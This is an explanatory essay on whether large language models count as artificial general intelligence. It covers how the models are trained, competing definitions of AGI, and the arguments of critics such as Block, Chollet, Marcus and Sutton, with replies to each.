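# Can large language models count as artificial general intelligence? The case against, and the replies

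## What large language models are and what AGI has been taken to mean

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text, and now often images and code, to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with the breadth and adaptability of human intelligence, as opposed to one that only plays chess or only recognises faces. Some people hold that LLMs already are AGI, or nearly so. Others think they are the wrong kind of system to be AGI. The two camps disagree both about what the models can do and about what the words mean, and these disagreements are easy to confuse.

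### From predicting text to carrying out tasks

An LLM reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "She put the kettle on and made a cup of", for example, a model might give "tea" a probability of 0.80, "coffee" 0.12 and "cocoa" 0.03, with the remaining 0.05 spread over all other tokens. (These numbers are invented.) If the training document continues with "coffee", the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, so that "coffee" becomes a little more likely after those words, say 0.13. It then does the same for each later token in the document.

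In their textbook, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity that this process pushes upward as

$$L = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is the actual token at position $i$, the model's input is the $k$ tokens before it, and $\Theta$ stands for the weights. Raising the probability of "coffee" from 0.12 to 0.13 raises its term in the sum from about −2.12 to −2.04. If the model had given the true word a probability of only 0.001, the term would have been −6.9, so the formula heavily penalizes confident mistakes. This stage, called pretraining, needs no human labels because the correct next token is already in the text, which is why developers can use trillions of tokens.

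The LessWrong forum post *next token prediction is a misleading term* describes the loop in which a model produces text. The model outputs its probabilities, a program picks one token at random in proportion to them and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time.

A model fresh from pretraining may well respond to a question with four more questions, since exam papers look like that. To get it to answer, developers use instruction training. They collect requests paired with good replies, often with the reasoning written out, and train the model to reproduce the replies. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, but the model now imitates an expert answering rather than the web at large. Preference tuning usually follows, in which people or another model compare replies and the training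 program makes the preferred kind more likely.

Companies rarely publish full details of how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for a mid-sized model in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The team trained the larger version on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 100 billion that included many long documents. This took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. The later stages, including instruction training, took about nine days.

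Those nine days also covered reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program changes the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. It works best where a computer can check the result: a mathematical answer is right or wrong, and a piece of code passes its tests or doesn't. The best-documented early case comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers took a pretrained model, skipped instruction training on purpose, and rewarded it only for correct final answers and for setting out its reasoning and its answer in the required format. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. The program then scored each attempt against the others in its group:

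$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If four of the sixteen attempts are right and all sixteen are correctly formatted, each right one gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce whatever the right attempts contained. No human showed the model how to reason. Over training, its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average human entrant's.

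The answers also got longer, as the model began to write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before its final answer. It checked steps and tried other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Written reasoning helps a model build on earlier steps, because each token it writes becomes part of the text it reads for the next one. Developers now build it into most of their strongest models. The DeepSeek figures are already out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

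The last step is to let the model act. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as an LLM plus a harness, the software that passes the model information, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. OpenAI reports in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that this model can fill in online forms, install and test software, and analyse scientific data in this way. In the company's coding tool, it can also keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier windows.

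Notes matter because the weights normally stay fixed while a model is in use. A model can pick up a task from a few examples in its context window (in-context learning), but it loses what it learned when that text is removed, unless the harness has saved it. The choice of harness can also change a result drastically. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, an organisation that tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games, gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with a minimal harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. So "the model" in an argument about AGI can mean the network alone or the network with its harness, and people do not always say which.

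### "It only predicts the next token"

Probably the most common objection to calling an LLM intelligent is that it only predicts the next token. That is a fair description of pretraining, but it fits the finished system less well. The system still produces one token at a time, but after further training its probabilities no longer estimate how a web document would continue. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning strengthens any line of reasoning that ends in a correct answer, whether or not a person would have written it. DeepSeek's model began mixing English and Chinese within a single solution, which people rarely do in writing and which a model that only imitated human text would be unlikely to do.

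People who like the phrase can fairly reply that prediction still takes up most of the training, at least where figures have been published. For Olmo 3, it took 47 of 56 days. They can add that a model that never produced a right answer would have nothing to learn from in reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek's model started at 15.6%.

Scott Alexander has a different complaint about the phrase in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He thinks it confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human beings for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, training on prediction could produce a network that does arithmetic by a real method, because a real method predicts the next token in a worked sum better than guessing does.

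*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, pushes this further with a transcript of a physics student questioning an old professor. It argues that knowing the physics helps a model predict the professor's reply. That seems right, but it shows only that understanding would be useful for prediction, not that training produced it. A model could also improve its score by recalling a similar transcript or picking up on surface habits of phrasing. Finding out which of these a given model relies on takes experiments, so the training objective alone doesn't settle the question for either side.

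### How researchers' jargon became a company term

In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and fellow AI researcher Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", he writes. Goertzel adds that he learned some years later that the Maryland researcher Mark Gubrud had already used the term in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks.

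The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same thing. Goertzel disliked it partly because it implied that everyone else's work was "weak AI", and partly because it already had a meaning in philosophy, from John Searle's discussion of whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence" had the advantage that psychologists had long used it for the *g* factor, the common element behind people's scores on different mental tests. Goertzel still had doubts about the word "general", since no real system will be good at everything.

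In those years a small, unfashionable group used the term. In Musser's *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Goertzel recalls that people who talked of building real thinking machines were considered cranks. The group expected machines to eventually surpass human ability, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". In the same period, Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 published definitions of intelligence into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition also doesn't mention humans or set a threshold.

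OpenAI defined AGI in its charter in 2018. Under its 2019 partnership with Microsoft, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once AGI arrived, so the companies needed a threshold for deciding when it had. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces what happened next. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed in 2023 to a purely financial test, under which AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) published an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft no longer depend on technical progress, and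 Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in effect.

That same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new company principles that focused less on a future AGI than the old charter had, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). But by September the company was saying that AGI might have arrived with Astra or be imminent.

By then the term had picked up other meanings. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains in Musser's article that many people now say AGI when they mean superhuman intelligence, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious. Intelligence concerns what a system can do and learn, and consciousness concerns whether it has any experience at all. The two may turn out to be connected, but showing this takes a separate argument, of the kind that *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*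 (2022) attempts.

### Three definitions

Most serious arguments about whether LLMs are AGI rely on one of three definitions, often without naming it. One is in OpenAI's charter. Another is from ARC Prize, which based its definition on *On the Measure of Intelligence*, by the AI researcher François Chollet (2019). ARC Prize also runs the tests that grew out of that paper. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most recent definition, and was written by a group of more than thirty that includes Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of LLMs.

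| | Wording | What it measures | Does the amount of training matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Results at work | No |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can" | How much experience a new skill takes | Yes, it is the whole point |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | The range of human mental abilities | No, but the system must be able to retain new information |

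The charter definition requires a machine to do the work better than people do and without close supervision, regardless of how it became able to. It leaves a good deal open, such as which humans the machine must outperform, and whether "most" work means most jobs or most wages.

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by output. He argues that an engineer can produce skill at a fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. When a person plays chess well, we can infer general intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the person must have used some general ability to learn it. The inference fails for a chess program, because the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. Chollet's alternative measure roughly divides the skill a system gains by the experience and prior knowledge it needed to gain it, with more credit when the new task is further from anything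 the system has met. On this view, an exam result proves intelligence only if the exam tests the ability to learn new things.

Hendrycks and colleagues model their definition of AGI on the human mind. They take a list of abilities from the psychology of intelligence testing and group them into ten areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory and the long-term storage of new information. They leave out physical skills and say they mean "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". A system has to do well in all ten areas to qualify. In 2025 they scored GPT-5 at 57% overall and 0% for long-term storage.

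A hypothetical case shows how far apart these definitions are. Suppose a company spent ten years and a huge budget recording how people do paid work, then trained an agent, the Clerk, on all the recordings. The Clerk drafts contracts, settles insurance claims, reads X-rays, writes software and runs warehouses full of robots, all without supervision and better than the people who used to do these jobs. But it needs ten thousand rounds to learn to play a newly invented board game passably, while a person needs three. And if it is told on Monday that a client has changed her name, by Thursday it is using the old name again, because Monday's conversation is no longer in its context window.

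The Clerk is AGI by OpenAI's definition but not close to it by Chollet's, because its makers used training data to give it every one of its skills. It also falls short of the standard in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, an educated adult, who can learn a board game and remember a name.

If the Clerk instead had an ordinary adult's memory and quickness to learn, but none of its professional training, it would pass as a well-educated adult and perhaps pass Chollet's test too. It would not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which no individual human has ever met, because a well-educated adult does not outperform nurses, welders and tax lawyers at their own jobs.

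One could object that the original Clerk is impossible. Jobs change all the time, and a system that couldn't learn on the spot would soon fall behind the people it replaced, so anything that met the economic definition would have to meet something like Chollet's as well. This objection has some force, but the company could collect fresh data and retrain the Clerk every month, at great expense, and its customers might never notice the difference. Chollet would credit the company's engineers with that adaptation. OpenAI's definition doesn't clearly exclude the retrained Clerk, unless "highly autonomous" covers learning as well as working.

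Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tried something similar on a real claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on human mental abilities or on efficient learning, and he could not judge it under the economic definition without data on how much labour the systems had replaced. He did all the scoring himself, on evidence that is now old, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight. Even so, better models will not settle a disagreement between people who define AGI differently.

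### Four positions

The harshest critics say that an LLM is a village idiot with an eidetic memory. In their view, it can recall nearly everything it has read, but it thinks poorly and needs constant correction on anything new. They attribute its apparent intelligence to memory.

A more moderate group accepts that the models reason and are extremely useful, but thinks they still lack something that general intelligence requires. Its members disagree about what is missing. The AI researcher Joscha Bach tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less data, without needing to take in the entire internet. Goertzel used Astra and found that it did only what he could have done himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

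Others think AGI is already here. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued this in a 2023 essay, on the basis that the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is narrow despite its superhuman arithmetic, and he thinks the first LLMs were already general although they were barely articulate.

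The remaining position is that AGI is not a single threshold. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring how widely and reliably a model performs instead of searching for an inner quality called intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is the wrong standard for AGI because it isn't general either.

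## The view that language models have memory without intelligence

Some people call an LLM a village idiot with an eidetic memory, which concedes that it has a remarkable ability. Someone with an eidetic memory can recall a page almost as if it were still in view. A villager with such a memory who had read the whole library could recite the boiling point of mercury, the rules of cricket and the usual treatment for gout, and he would seem learned until somebody asked him to work something out. The phrase is informal and doesn't come from any particular critic. It is unrelated to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's scale from village idiot to Einstein, which illustrates how small the differences between human minds are compared with the full range of possible minds.

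### The argument step by step

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophy paper that rejects the view, gives a compact version of it: LLMs have stored the answers to a great many questions, and they use shallow rules of thumb to stretch those answers over new prompts. A fuller version goes like this:

1. A correct answer can come from reasoning, or from recalling something that another person worked out.
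2. The training data cover most of the questions people ask.
3. So a model's success on familiar questions does not show that it reasons.
4. On new work, where recall fails, a person has to keep correcting the model.
5. So the breadth of its abilities is breadth of recall.

Hardly anyone disputes that recall can pass for reasoning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) likens this to a student who finds the answer key to a test on the internet and copies it out. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained neural networks on data with random labels. The networks learned the assigned label for millions of items, even though there was no principle behind the labels to understand. Networks of this general kind can clearly learn a lot by rote.

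Language models also have a lot of text to memorize. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says in an interview covered by Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* that a typical LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens. A person reading twelve hours a day would need some 400,000 years to read that much. He concludes that a model may feel like having a PhD beside you, but is really a system with a gigantic memory that does not invent new solutions. Our habits may add to the impression of intelligence. *Process vs. Product*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, points out that we overrate the model because we tend to ask generic, shallow questions, which are the ones a library of patterns handles best.

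Exams written for humans make the problem worse. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that they rest on an unstated assumption that the candidate has not memorised thousands of books and large parts of the internet. A law student who passes the bar exam must have picked up some general skill in applying rules to facts, because no student could memorise every past question and its model answer. An LLM might have come close to memorising them all. The essay also reports that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. The likely explanation is contamination, meaning that the earlier problems were in its training data.

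The argument so far is hard to fault, but it shows only that one kind of evidence is very weak. A student who had the answer key may still know the subject. To conclude that a model has *only* recall, the critic needs evidence about new work, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that people have to keep correcting the model.

Users see some of that correction happen. Marcus wrote in 2025 that LLMs were still unpredictable enough to need a human in the loop in most cases. Companies may also make corrections that users never see. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports Chollet's argument that when LLMs seem to improve in their weak areas, it is often because human annotators have made superficial, brittle fixes. On this account, if a model fails a type of puzzle and passes it months later, the improvement probably comes from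 people paid to write out solutions to similar puzzles.

That charge fits instruction training well, since this training does consist of imitating good replies. It fits reinforcement learning much less well, because DeepSeek's model got far better at competition mathematics without any human solutions to imitate.

A system can also need correction without lacking intelligence. A new employee needs plenty of correcting in the first month, mostly because nobody has yet explained how the firm does things. An LLM whose weights stay fixed may remain in that position permanently. That would be a serious defect, but a system that reasons could have it too. Errors would support the critics if the model had all the information it needed and still couldn't work out what followed.

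### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block made a precursor of this argument in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which describes a machine that converses perfectly but has no intelligence. Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever the other party types. That view derives from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

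Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. A large, clever and well-funded team could in principle write down every conversation in which one side's remarks make sense, perhaps by asking at each point what Block's Aunt Bertha would reply. The machine stores all of these conversations on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. When the judge answers, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

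Every reply from Block's machine makes sense, yet he concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block therefore holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what happens inside the system producing it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. OpenAI's charter defines AGI only by results, so a system's internal workings don't affect whether it qualifies. Chollet's complaint about chess programs is closely related to Block's view.

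In Block's human version of the example, "an idiot with a photographic memory" could hold a brilliant philosophical conversation if brilliant philosophers supplied the lines. He partly retracts this in a note, because someone who wants to seem clever and realises that memorising lines would work has at least some capacity for thought, which the tape machine lacks.

One objection is that by this reasoning no machine could be intelligent, since people design all of them. Block's reply matters a good deal for LLMs. He says that if engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own and not our parents'. The tape machine is stupid because its processing is so elementary, and it would be equally stupid if it had come together by cosmic accident, without programmers.

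Block's argument therefore doesn't directly show that LLMs are unintelligent, because no team wrote their replies in advance and their weights come from a learning process. If the argument works, it shows that good conversation can't settle whether a model is intelligent, and that we also need to find out how the model produces its replies. Some philosophers doubt that the argument works. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour reveals this, with no need to appeal to its inner workings.

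Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, a reply to a commentary in *Nature* that declared AGI had arrived. He argues that engineers built LLMs to produce language that looks like the product of thought, so treating that language as evidence of thought is circular. This seems right about tests of fluency, but it is less convincing about tests with answers that someone can check. If a company trains a system to write correct proofs, the system has to produce correct ones, because a proof that merely looks correct will fail the check.

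### Why no real model is a lookup table

An obvious objection to Block's machine is that it would be too large. He considered an estimate on which there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation uses about a hundred of them. That gives $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block's main answer was that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. He added that some version of it might be physically possible too. A critic of LLMs can't appeal to logical possibility, because LLMs are real systems with limited storage.

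The same kind of sum works for a modern model. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a prompt of 100 tokens, which is a short paragraph. The number of possible prompts is

$$50{,}000^{100} = (5 \times 10^{4})^{100} \approx 10^{470}$$

LeCun's 30 trillion tokens of training text contain at most 30 trillion passages of 100 tokens, one starting at each token, so they cover at most about one in $10^{456}$ possible prompts of that length.

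Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so suppose, very conservatively, that only two tokens would make sense at each position. That still leaves $2^{100}$ sensible prompts, or about $10^{30}$, which is some 40,000 trillion times the number of passages in the training data. The model also has too few weights to store them all. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model whose size the company published, had about 175 billion.

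*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that a table of conversations grows exponentially as the conversations get longer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each extra token makes the table 50,000 times bigger. But an LLM uses the same weights for a prompt of ten tokens as for one of ten thousand.

When a model gives a sensible answer to a paragraph that nobody has written before, it therefore did not find that paragraph in storage. The calculation rules out only that mechanism, and only for new prompts, so it doesn't show that the model reasoned. If someone asks for the capital of Peru, a stored answer is still the obvious explanation.

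### What survives: interpolation between stored patterns

A more careful critic says that the model stores patterns and fills in the gaps between them, which mathematicians call interpolation. Suppose a visitor remembers that a taxi ride of 2 kilometres cost $8 and one of 4 kilometres cost $12. She can guess $10 for 3 kilometres without knowing how the city sets its fares. If she uses the same pattern to estimate the fare to the airport, 40 kilometres away, she gets $84, which is far too high if the city charges a flat airport fare of $50.

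*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes a toy translator that does something similar with words. It files each English word under its pairs of neighbouring letters and stores it with a French translation, such as *chaton* for "kitten". If the translator is given the new word "kitty", it correctly outputs *chaton*, because the pairs "ki", "it" and "tt" match the entry for "kitten". The same method would also wrongly translate the "kit" in "first-aid kit" as *chaton*.

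The patterns in an LLM can be far more abstract than pairs of letters, and might include the layout of a legal contract or the usual order of steps in a proof. This lets the critic explain much of an LLM's apparent originality. No one may have written a sonnet about value-added tax before, but the training data contain many sonnets and a great deal about tax, and the model can produce something in between. In a well-known comparison that Yetman discusses, the writer Ted Chiang likens an LLM to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding fine detail. On Chiang's account, an LLM has lost the exact words of its training text, so its output looks new when it is a reconstruction.

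This version is much harder to refute, partly because it includes so many concessions. Yetman replies that a system which compares new inputs with stored features, and computes its output from the match, is processing internal representations. Cognitive scientists explain a lot of human thinking in the same terms. He also accepts the comparison with compression, but argues that it supports the opposite conclusion, because the best predictor of a body of data is also its best compressor. The rules of addition take up much less space than a list of a million sums, so a network under enough pressure to compress could end up learning the rules.

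Millière and Buckner draw on empiricists such as Hume, who thought that intelligence might consist of copying patterns from experience flexibly enough. They accept that LLMs can regurgitate large pieces of text, but argue that the models also blend patterns flexibly enough to produce something new.

A critic who says "it's only interpolation" therefore has to name something that interpolation can't do. Otherwise the claim fits any possible behaviour, including ours. *Against LLM reductionism*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, makes a similar objection to the word "just". People call a model "just a lookup table" or "just autocomplete", and then assume that it can't cope with anything unlike its training data, which is the point in dispute.

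### What the critics think is missing

In a February 2024 statement that Willison (2024) recorded, Chollet called LLMs "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" and said that they work by memorisation and interpolation. He thought this could be tremendously useful for automating a known task that resembles the training data. He said that memorisation is enough for a fixed set of familiar situations, but not when a system has to adapt to something new.

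Francois Chollet's puzzle test, ARC-AGI-1, seemed to support this view. In each puzzle, the test-taker has to work out a rule on the spot. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, models grew enormously after he introduced the test in 2019 but hardly improved on it. Even GPT-4.5 reached only about 10%, while people consistently score above 95%.

Other kinds of system later began to pass ARC-AGI-1. In January 2025 Chollet wrote, in remarks Willison also collected, that passing the test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning at least some ability to handle unfamiliar problems. He said a system that passes has something beyond memorised skill, although the test reveals little about how much. He traces the change to 2024, when researchers turned to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts to a problem while working on it. By late 2025, in *Benchmarking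 Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) had narrowed his complaint to large-scale pretraining, which he said "has plateaued on true generalization". His 2024 statement still summarises the memory view well, although his own position has since changed.

Marcus thinks LLMs lack depth. He proposed calling them "broad, shallow intelligence" because they can attempt almost any kind of problem, and their replies nearly always contain the right sort of language but are rarely trustworthy. His example is riddles about getting people or animals across a river in a small boat. He wants a system that solves these by reasoning about boats and rivers, and he thinks LLMs answer by superficial analogy with the wording of similar riddles online. When a model does sound deep, he suspects it is repeating someone else's deep analysis.

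Marcus also thinks people are easily impressed by LLMs because of the Eliza effect, the tendency to credit programs with human abilities. In a 2025 lecture quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he called LLMs "deeply flawed imitators" that prey on this tendency. The effect is named after ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and answering with stock questions. Block mentions that the secretary of ELIZA's inventor asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The effect is a good reason to distrust a favourable impression from a chat, but it doesn't explain how a model could get a hard problem right when a computer is marking the answer.

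The best-known slogan on this side of the argument is "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues. "Stochastic" refers to the role of chance in picking each token, and "parrots" to repeating words without knowing what they mean. In the passage Yetman quotes, Bender and colleagues describe an LLM as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by how likely those forms are to occur together.

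Yetman sees two ways to read this slogan. It could mean only that an LLM produces text based on how words are distributed in its training data. That is true, but it describes only the task, which a system might do by any method, including reasoning. Or it could mean that the model draws its output at random from a stored table of word combinations, which is a claim about the method and could be false. People who use the slogan often seem to move from the uncontroversial reading to the controversial one.

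Bender and colleagues also made the larger argument that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. This goes further than the village idiot comparison in one respect, since the idiot at least knows what the words he recites refer to. Mind Matters (2026) repeats the charge bluntly, arguing that LLMs only predict text and that no amount of extra data or computing power will teach them how words relate to the world. It favors future systems that work like the tax program TurboTax, which uses an LLM to write the messages users see but leaves the calculations to a system that human experts designed.

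Critics can point to a 2025 survey of 475 AI experts by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, cited in the Effective Altruism Forum post on Chollet, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result counts against optimism about scaling, but it doesn't support the view that language models have memory without intelligence. Someone can doubt that bigger models will reach AGI and still believe that the present ones reason.

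### What the view predicts

If recall does all the work, four things should be true of the models, and people can check each of them.

If this view is right, the models should reproduce long passages of their training text word for word. They do so at least sometimes. Millière and Buckner point to lawsuits, including one by *The New York Times*, that document substantial copying of copyrighted text. But memorisation doesn't rule out intelligence, since a person can know a poem by heart and also do algebra. The critics therefore need to show that a model's correct answers generally depend on its having stored the same answer or a very similar one. Researchers can start to test this by measuring how much the models memorise, and they can also examine what happens inside the network while it produces an answer.

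If a language model has memory without intelligence, its accuracy should fall sharply when a familiar problem is altered. Mind Matters (2023) suggested testing this with a well-known card puzzle, and reported that an LLM could give the standard answer but failed once the number of cards or their colours changed. The usual version has three cards, one red on both sides, one black on both sides, and one with a side of each colour. You draw a card at random and see a red side. The chance that the other side is also red is 2/3, because two of the three red sides belong to the all-red card. If a second all-red card is added, four of the five red sides are on all-red cards, so the answer becomes 4/5. A system that has only memorised the puzzle will still answer 2/3. People also make more mistakes when a familiar puzzle changes, so a modest drop in accuracy could come from careless reasoning, but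 a system with nothing but recall should get nearly all the altered versions wrong.

If language models have only memory, they should produce no new results. The interpolation version of this view has to allow some, since applying a known method to a neighbouring problem can yield something new, as it does in much ordinary human research. Critics should therefore say in advance how far from existing work a result must be to count against their view. This is somewhat urgent, because even *Jagged Intelligence*, a sceptical essay, lists long-standing problems in mathematics and biology that AI has helped people to solve.

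Finally, the memory view implies that a 2026 model should need correcting on unfamiliar work as often as a 2023 one. On familiar work, corrections should become rarer whether or not the view is correct, because larger training sets let models answer more questions from memory. A fair test would give successive models tasks of equal difficulty and count how often a person has to step in. The tasks would have to be new each time, because earlier tasks and their corrections may have entered the training data.

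## The view that language models are capable but lack something general intelligence requires

Some critics accept that LLMs reason but deny that they are AGI. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, calls LLMs an amazing scientific breakthrough in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview. But he says fluent language makes up only 20 or 25% of intelligence. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). But he thinks they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

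Answering this view takes different evidence from answering the charge of mere recall. If a model solves a problem unlike anything in its training data, that weakens the village idiot comparison but not Sutton's position, because he never denied that a model could do this. Answering him requires showing either that the models have the ability he says they lack or that general intelligence doesn't need it. LeCun makes both objections. In May 2026 he still said that LLMs weren't intelligent, because intelligence is what you use when you don't already know what to do, but he also has a theory about what they are missing.

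### Learning from experience

Sutton set out his argument in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Following the computer scientist John McCarthy, he defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In his view, predicting the next token doesn't count as a goal because it changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he says, no reply is right or wrong. A chess program can look for the move that wins, but an LLM in a conversation gets no signal of whether it said the right thing, even after the other person answers.

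He also thinks an LLM can't be surprised. If asked how a customer will react to a price rise, a model will give an answer. If the customer then does something quite different, the model's weights don't change, and it will make the same prediction tomorrow.

Sutton wants a system that acts, observes the results and adjusts throughout its life. Rewards are often a long way off, so such a system needs a running estimate of how well things are going. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, then captures a bishop and raises the estimate to 60%. That rise strengthens the program's tendency to make such moves, long before the game is over. This is temporal difference learning, one of the methods Sutton is known for. He thinks a founder who spends ten years building a company learns from signs of progress in much the same way.

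He doesn't think any amount of training in advance could replace it. His big world hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains so many other minds. Developers can teach a model what clients generally like, but they can't teach it in advance what a particular new client will like.

The best reply comes from Patel, the interviewer, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He accepts that LLMs lack continual learning, but not that imitating people is the wrong place to start. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and pretraining gets a network to the point where it sometimes solves an Olympiad problem. Patel compares this to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which began with human games and became superhuman. AlphaZero later did better without any human games, but that didn't make AlphaGo a failure. Sutton answers, mostly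 from history, that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get stuck with it, and others overtake them. He may be right about that even if LLMs reach AGI first.

Sutton's claim about goals has held up less well. He conceded to Patel that a model trained on mathematics in some way has the goal of finding a proof, though he thinks learning about the physical world is different. An agent that runs a piece of software, reads the error message and tries another fix is also pursuing a goal, and it finds out from the world whether it has succeeded. It also responds to surprises while they remain in its context window, but the notes it has afterwards can be a poor substitute for practice.

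Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, explains in the Sequoia interview that developers keep the weights fixed because updating a network on a single example tends to damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The makers of the coding tool Cursor get around this by pooling data from many users before each update, but that doesn't help a single user who wants to teach the model one thing. Sutton thinks the problem can be solved by giving each weight its own learning rate, so that most hardly change, and by continually adding new units to the network. Javed doubts that this would work on an existing LLM, but he thinks developers could train a new one this way from the start. So although the two built a company on this criticism, neither thinks that language models are incapable of continual learning in principle.

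### A model of the physical world

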